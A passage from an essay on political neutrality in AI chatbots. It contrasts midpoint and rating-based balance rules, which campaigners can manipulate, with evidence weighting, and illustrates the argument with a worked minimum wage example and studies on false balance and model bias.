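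A simple calculation, not from the study, shows how this could work. Let x measure how far an answer leans towards the second of two sides, from 0 to 1. Suppose the first side's approval is 1 − x and the second side's is x. The two are equal at x = 0.5. Now suppose the second side marks every answer down by 0.2, so its approval is x − 0.2. The two are then equal at x = 0.6, so the second side gets a more favourable answer by rating every answer lower.

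In general, withholding an amount w of approval moves the balance by w/2, just as moving a pole by d moves the middle by d/2. If the first side also withholds 0.2, the balance returns to 0.5, but each side's approval is only 0.3.

The study's averages suggest that withholding a modest amount of approval could change which answer counts as neutral. If liberals had marked every answer down by 0.15, GPT-5.4's default would have been the most evenly approved, with 0.60 from conservatives and 0.57 from liberals. If conservatives had done so, the one-sided conservative answer would have won, with 0.59 and 0.48. The researchers also tried choosing the answer with the highest approval from its less satisfied side. On the same averages, that rule would have kept the balanced answer if conservatives had withheld approval, but not if liberals had.

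A side might also withhold approval sincerely. Stray and colleagues attribute the large losses on issues such as abortion to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. After reading a balanced answer on school vouchers, one participant objected that "there are not two sides of this coin". The method is therefore open to a form of one-sided radicalization. If one side becomes less willing to hear its opponents, the point of equal approval will shift towards that side, even if its policy demands haven't changed.

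Asking people whether an answer is fair might reduce the problem. When participants rated fairness, the balanced answer scored at most 2% below a one-sided answer that agreed with them. This suggests that many people can dislike an answer and still admit that it is fair. A determined campaigner could lie about fairness too.

The method also requires a list of sides, which Stray and colleagues suggest deriving from the distribution of opinion. If there is room for k sides, any group that makes up at least 1/k of the population and holds similar views would be sure of representation. With four sides, that means a quarter of the public. A campaign to abolish the minimum wage, or to raise it to $90, couldn't gain a place through publicity alone. But a major party whose voters had radicalized along with it would keep its place, and someone would still have to choose k.

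To discourage strategic ratings, a developer could recruit raters at random and not tell them how it will use their answers. The participants in the 2026 study had no particular reason to think that a low mark would change what a chatbot wrote. But if a popular chatbot were trained on such ratings, that would be hard to keep secret, and campaigners on both sides would have a reason to urge their supporters to mark down every balanced answer.

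## Weighing evidence instead of splitting the difference

Every rule for finding a middle uses people's positions or their ratings of answers, which campaigners can always try to change. *Evidence weighting* instead gives each claim weight according to the evidence for it, regardless of who holds it or how far apart the sides are. If campaigners demand a higher or lower minimum wage, the model assesses that proposal but does not count the demand itself as evidence of what the wage should be.

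The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the question into factual claims and value claims.
2. For each factual claim, judge the evidence and state how confident the answer is.
3. For each value claim, describe the main positions without recommending a point between them.
4. Say which value judgements would change the conclusion.

Andrew Hall, one of the researchers behind the questions in the *Washington Post* test, recommends a similar distinction in Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*. He wants models to set out the trade-offs and main perspectives when the evidence is mixed or values conflict, but to tell users when the evidence is overwhelming. Google's Gemini failed to do the latter in February 2024, when someone asked whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society and it replied that each individual had to decide.

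### The procedure applied to the minimum wage

One factual claim in the wage dispute is that a higher minimum would cost jobs. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, reports how a panel of economists at leading American universities responded to a statement that low-skilled people would find it "noticeably harder" to get jobs if the federal minimum rose. 38% agreed, 36% disagreed and 27% were uncertain. One who agreed wrote that high unemployment among low-skilled workers showed that wages were already too high. One who disagreed wrote that the evidence "pretty decisively shows no employment effect".

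Some of this disagreement may not be factual. Two economists who both expect 1% of low-skilled workers to lose their jobs could answer differently if only one of them thinks 1% is noticeable. A model should therefore restate the claim as a quantity, such as how many jobs in every 1,000 a particular increase would eliminate.

The poll is also more than ten years old, and the statement didn't specify a wage. A model answering today should look for newer studies of actual increases, preferably of similar size and in places with similar pay. If those studies disagree, it should give a range and say its confidence is low. It shouldn't average the two camps' views into a prediction of moderate job losses, because the effect might be close to zero for small increases and severe for large ones.

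To illustrate the other steps, suppose 1,000 workers in a town all earn the current minimum wage of $12 an hour. Employers' groups propose $8 and unions propose $16. The model estimates from the research that raising the minimum to $16 would eliminate between 20 and 200 of these jobs. Workers who kept their jobs would gain $4 an hour, and the rest would lose $12 an hour.

Whether that is a good trade depends on a value judgement. Let w be how many times worse it is for one worker to lose a dollar through unemployment than for another to miss out on an extra dollar of pay. If J jobs disappear, the rise to $16 is worthwhile when

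4 × (1,000 − J) > 12 × w × J

For a rise to $24, the 4 becomes 12, because each remaining worker gains $12 an hour. Suppose the model estimates that $24 would eliminate between 50 and 600 jobs, a wider range because fewer places have tried an increase that large.

| w | Is $16 worthwhile if it costs 20 to 200 jobs? | Is $24 worthwhile if it costs 50 to 600 jobs? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Only if it costs fewer than 500 |
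| 5 | Only if it costs fewer than 63 | Only if it costs fewer than 167 |
| 20 | No | No |

A user who sets w at 1 should favour $16 wherever in the range the truth lies, and one who sets w at 20 should oppose it. For a user who sets w at 5, the answer depends on the research. The model can explain this without choosing a value for w.

If the unions raise their demand from $16 to $24, the midpoint between the two sides' demands rises from $12 to $16, while the model only adds the $24 column and leaves the $16 column unchanged. If the employers' groups called for abolishing the minimum wage, the model would likewise add a $0 column without changing its estimates for the other wages.

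A real answer would also have to consider prices, working hours and the owners' profits. Some value positions don't fit the formula. One person may believe that any full-time job should cover the cost of living, and another that the state should not set wages. The model can only describe these views and their implications.

When users still insist on a single figure, the model can ask which value judgement is closest to theirs, or give a figure for each of the main ones. Either reply is longer than "$16", and some people will find it annoying. But the user can see where the number came from, and neither side can change it by making a more extreme demand.

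### How balanced reporting misleads readers

*False balance* means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one. Critics of journalism have complained about it for decades. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 medical review, cites Boykoff and Boykoff's 2004 analysis of climate coverage, which found that giving sceptics equal time misrepresented an overwhelming scientific consensus. The review finds the same fault in coverage of a September 2025 American government announcement linking paracetamol to autism. News reports presented the president's warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

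The public underestimates how much climate scientists agree. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* gives a commonly cited figure of about 97% agreement that humans are causing global warming, while the public's estimates average between 57% and 67%.

False balance may not be the main reason. Merkley (2020) analysed over 280,000 news stories in *Are Experts (News)Worthy?*, covering ten issues on which scientists or economists largely agree. The stories mostly emphasized arguments in line with the experts and only occasionally cited contrarians. A more common problem was that they rarely mentioned what experts thought, and even more rarely that a consensus existed. A chatbot could make the same mistake by giving the correct view without saying how widely experts share it.

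Experiments can isolate the effect of balance. Koehler first asked people to estimate the overall scores of ten unnamed films, five that critics had praised and five they had disagreed about. Everyone saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each film had received. Some people also read one excerpt from each film's most positive review and one from its most negative.

The extra excerpts made people slightly worse at telling the praised films from the divisive ones, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations in the three versions of this experiment. On the 100-point scale, the effect was modest. The average estimate for praised films fell from 90.0 to 88.4 in the first version, and from 88.9 to 84.0 in the third, where people had to rate each excerpt before judging the film. But these people saw the exact review counts, which readers of a news story or a chatbot's overview rarely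 see.

In a second study, Koehler showed 393 people one of four statements about economic policy, with the percentages of the panel of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some also read a comment from each side. The comments had little effect on how people judged the two statements that divided the panel, one of which was about the minimum wage. For the other two, which 93% and 86% of the economists had endorsed, the comments made people think the economists agreed less and doubt more that the agreement was enough to guide government policy. The difference in the comments' effect between the two kinds of statement was statistically clear, but it explained only about 3% of the remaining variation in how much agreement people saw.

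One of Koehler's explanations resembles a midpoint default. Two opposing comments may lead people to picture two camps, which pulls their estimate towards an even split. He didn't test these explanations. He also chose topics on which people were unlikely to have strong opinions, so the effect might be larger or smaller for abortion or immigration.

These results suggest a problem with the balanced overviews that chatbots tend to write. It would be fair to give each camp of economists a paragraph on the minimum wage, but giving equal space to each side on whether humans are warming the planet could mislead the user even if every sentence were true.

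Telling people where the evidence points seems to help. In three experiments, Imundo and Rapp (2022) found that contrarian views about climate change made people think experts agreed less, even when presented alongside the consensus view and whether or not the contrarian had any expertise. People who then read a statement about the weight of evidence showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the consensus. Northwestern University (2022) reports that newsrooms could use such statements even when they present both sides.

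Koehler's result suggests that such a statement may not always be enough, because his readers already knew the exact split among the experts. Presentation may also matter, as he cites research in which figures about the scientific consensus on vaccines worked better with a photograph of the scientists. A chatbot usually has no photograph, but it can put the consensus first, explain the evidence for it, and give the dissenting view less space.

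### Wikipedia's rule of due weight

Under Wikipedia's *due weight* rule, an article should cover the significant viewpoints in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. A fringe view gets a brief mention or none, however loudly its supporters demand more.

Due weight is close to evidence weighting, but it depends on the sources that support a view rather than the reasons they give. On settled science, the two rules lead to about the same article. They could diverge when a good new study contradicts an old consensus, because a writer following due weight would wait for other sources to take up the study. Waiting helps because many surprising studies turn out to be wrong, and it keeps people from gaining space just by publishing a press release.

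The rule still requires judgment from the person or model applying it. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four models judge the neutrality of both encyclopedias' articles about 1,394 politicians. All four received a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's policy, which included covering viewpoints proportionally and not exaggerating fringe ones. DeepSeek's model rated 86.9% of the articles neutral, while Claude rated 25% neutral. When the researchers removed the definition for a sample of articles, 86.25% of the ratings stayed the same, so the models seem to have relied largely on standards they already had.

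Applying due weight also doesn't require a partisan tone. *CLINB* (2025), a test of how well models answer questions about climate change, uses one scale for accuracy according to mainstream science and another for whether the language is neutral and free of alarmism. A calm statement that humans are warming the planet can get full marks on both.

### Whether models can weigh evidence

A model that can state the scientific consensus might still abandon it when a user objects. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested this on three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The study collected 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccines and evolution, given to users who ranged from neutral to strongly sceptical.

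None of the models responded to climate scepticism with false balance. When the user was strongly sceptical, Llama used nearly three times as much language asserting the consensus. Qwen asserted it somewhat more, in a softer tone. Mistral hardly changed, apparently because it didn't detect the scepticism well. Cheon could distinguish strongly sceptical prompts from neutral ones perfectly using the internal activity of Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time using Mistral's.

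There were exceptions. Llama corrected myths less firmly when users were sceptical about vaccines. Over five turns of growing pressure about climate change, it corrected myths more firmly but stated the basic facts less firmly. Cheon mostly counted words and phrases, so these changes don't necessarily mean the answers became less accurate. The models are also much smaller than today's leading chatbots.

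Judging a new policy proposal requires weighing unfamiliar evidence, which is harder than reciting a known consensus. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested how well models weigh such evidence using biological hypotheses, such as whether a drug makes a gene less active in a certain kind of cancer cell. The models saw results from up to 16 related experiments and estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true.

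Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were reasonably good at ranking the hypotheses. Given a true one and a false one, they rated the true one as more likely about three-quarters of the time. But their probabilities were poor and tended to be too low. Half the hypotheses were true, and always answering 50% would have scored about as well on the usual measure of forecasting accuracy, which penalizes misplaced confidence.

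They also overreacted to individual results, and the order of the results affected their answers. A campaigner could exploit this without saying anything false, by making sure the model reads favourable studies first.

Igoe and colleagues trained a smaller open model by rewarding it for accurate probabilities, and it then beat both commercial models. When they trained a version on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, it kept between 26% and 70% of the improvement, depending on the area. Economics is further from biology than these areas are from one another, so a model would probably need training on economic evidence before anyone relied on its confidence about wages. For now, a range with reasons for it is more trustworthy than a precise percentage.

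### The objection that experts may be biased

Experts usually judge the evidence, and they may share a political lean. The study of published social science described earlier found a leftward tilt that had grown for decades. If economists with similar politics choose which questions to study and which results to believe, a model that follows them will pass on their bias as fact.

The model can reduce this risk by looking at why experts believe something. *A dangerous balancing act*, an article on science reporting, points out that a student's experiment can refute a Nobel laureate's hypothesis. On the minimum wage, a model should give more weight to a careful comparison of similar towns than to a petition signed by a hundred economists. It should also report the best criticism of the comparison, including any from economists in the minority. But judging a study's methods also takes expertise,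 and models learned theirs mostly from text that experts wrote.

Expert opinion doesn't always favour the same party. Republican leaders resist the expert consensus on some of Merkley's ten issues, and Democratic leaders resist it on others. Both Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning media outlets were less likely to cite experts when leaders of the party they favoured disagreed with those experts. This makes it harder to dismiss expert consensus as one party's opinion, though it doesn't prove that the experts are unbiased.

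Hall worries that a few experts could decide what counts as true for every model. He would let each company decide for itself, as long as it discloses when its models stay neutral and when they assert a conclusion. The drawback is that two chatbots could give different estimates of the same job losses, but users could at least compare their reasons, and one mistaken authority wouldn't mislead everyone.

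Taking the midpoint between the parties doesn't solve the problem of biased experts either. It lets the parties' positions decide a factual question, and parties have a bigger stake in the answer than most economists do.

### The objection that people can manufacture evidence

If models respond to evidence, campaigners have a reason to produce misleading evidence. The 1995 Leipzig Declaration, which claimed to refute the consensus on climate change, had 105 signatories. According to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, many of them worked in unrelated fields, and 12 denied having signed it. A model that only counted signatures would have wrongly concluded that there was a substantial scientific dispute.

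Manufactured studies could do more damage than a list of names. The user who puts w at 5 opposes a rise to $16 if it would eliminate 63 or more jobs. Suppose ten independent studies find an average loss of 50 jobs. If employers' groups pay for a study with an estimate of 200, the average of all eleven rises to about 64, and the model's answer to this user is that the rise isn't worthwhile. If the ten studies had found an average of 70, the answer would already be against the rise, and unions could reverse it by paying for two studies with estimates of zero, which would bring the average down to about 58.

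Weighing evidence makes manipulation harder, though still possible. Anyone can issue a press release demanding $24, but a study needs data and a method, both of which other researchers can check. A model can also give less weight to studies that nobody has replicated or whose sponsors gain from the result, as long as it treats unions' and employers' studies alike.

These safeguards work slowly, and a chatbot that searches the web may find a new study months before anyone has checked it. The biology results also suggest that models give new evidence too much weight. The commissioned study may be the only one on a newly proposed tax. In that case, the model should say that the evidence is limited and explain who paid for the study.

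### The objection that truthfulness makes models lean left

Some evidence suggests that training models to be truthful also makes them more left-wing. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models, which score answers so that another model can learn from the scores. They trained models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements about topics such as science and everyday facts. They then had these models score 13,855 pairs of statements, each pair containing a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic.

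In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. Larger models usually leaned further left. Political content in the collections couldn't explain the lean, because there was very little of it and the researchers had removed what they found. Wording that happened to be typical of both false and right-leaning statements probably explained the lean for one collection, but not for the other three.

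The lean also varied by topic. It was strongest on labour unions, while right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation and the death penalty. The estimate for the minimum wage didn't differ significantly from the baseline. These results come from small reward models and statements written by GPT-3.5, so they are weak evidence about how far current chatbots lean.

One later explanation is that the facts favour the left. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) argues that an honest model will contradict denial of climate change and vaccine effectiveness, which is more common on the far right. But this doesn't fit the results by topic very well. In the models trained on truth, the lean on climate change was barely larger than the baseline, while the lean on labour unions, where much of the dispute is about values, was several times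 larger.

Hagendorff also argues that developers train models to avoid harm and be fair, which are moral priorities of the left, but not to value loyalty, authority or tradition. That may well explain part of the lean in commercial models, but his argument is about the values developers choose, and a model doesn't have to adopt those values to weigh evidence. In the third step, a model would describe a conservative's concern for tradition and a progressive's concern for equality equally well.

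Another explanation is that models reproduce the opinions in their training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found between 1.66 and 6.29 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones in the training datasets it examined. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' stances (r = 0.88). Eight issues is a small sample, but if this explanation is right, a model could mistake the most common opinion in its training data for the best-supported one.

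Counting how often a model agrees with each side can't show whether its judgement is biased, since one side may be right more often on the questions asked. A developer could learn more by comparing the model's earlier estimates with later research and checking which way the errors went. If the model underestimated job losses from wage increases much more often than it overestimated them, its estimates would be biased towards the unions, while the opposite pattern would show a bias towards the employers.

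### The objection that accuracy can cost trust

An accurate answer may seem biased to people who dislike it. In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), Hall says that factually correct answers won't always look neutral, and that even a just-the-facts tone may strike people as biased. In his team's survey, described earlier, Americans were also more willing to trust and use models that gave neutrally worded answers.

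A model is less useful when people distrust it, even if it is right. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that people are harder to persuade when they think a model is politically biased. Republicans in the study were warned that chatbots might lean left, and Democrats that they might lean right. A party that can't change a model's answer could therefore still weaken the model's influence by accusing it of bias.

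If a developer responded by making the model hedge on facts that one party disputes, either party could control the model's answers just by complaining. Hall's survey doesn't support such hedging either, because it used contentious questions with no single correct answer, such as whether to keep the death penalty. People who like to hear both sides of that debate may not want to hear both sides on whether vaccines cause autism.

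Stating a consensus plainly doesn't have to drive sceptics away. Białek, Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *COVID-19 vaccine skeptics are persuaded by pro-vaccine expert consensus messaging*, found that information about expert agreement could persuade people who doubted the vaccines. A model can also acknowledge what a sceptic gets right, such as that a vaccine has side effects, before correcting what she gets wrong. If she still distrusts the answer, the developer has to either accept her distrust or let the model mislead her.

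### Disputes about values and what campaigners can still change

Evidence helps less when people agree about the facts. For example, one person may believe that murderers deserve the death penalty, and another that the state should never kill a prisoner. No study could show which of them is right, and a position halfway between them might satisfy neither.

Evidence can still matter to some people in such a dispute. Someone who supports the death penalty only because she thinks it deters murder should change her mind if good research finds no deterrent effect, but someone who supports it as just punishment has no reason to. An answer that explains this difference helps both of them more than one that only says the issue is complex.

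Campaigners can still influence which value positions the model describes and how much space each one gets. Suppose a movement argues that the minimum wage should let any full-time worker rent a two-bedroom flat. If the movement becomes prominent, the model may give that principle its own paragraph. A campaign to abolish the minimum wage could likewise gain a paragraph for the principle that adults should be free to agree on any wage. Readers may then overestimate support for both ideas.

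The model needs some threshold for which positions to include, and weighing evidence doesn't supply one. In Stray's example, a chatbot that always presented the case for a flat earth would be tiresome, but a user who asks about that belief may need to hear its arguments. Random surveys could show how many people hold each value position, but someone would still have to choose a cut-off. Surveys would also miss some positions that matter a great deal to a small group, such as disabled workers for whom the law allows a lower minimum wage.

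Stray also points out that a writer can mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention. Unions would like an answer about wages to begin with how many families struggle to pay rent, and employers' groups with how many small firms might close. Both facts may belong in the answer, but evidence about them can't show which should come first. A developer could vary the order at random so that neither side always comes first.
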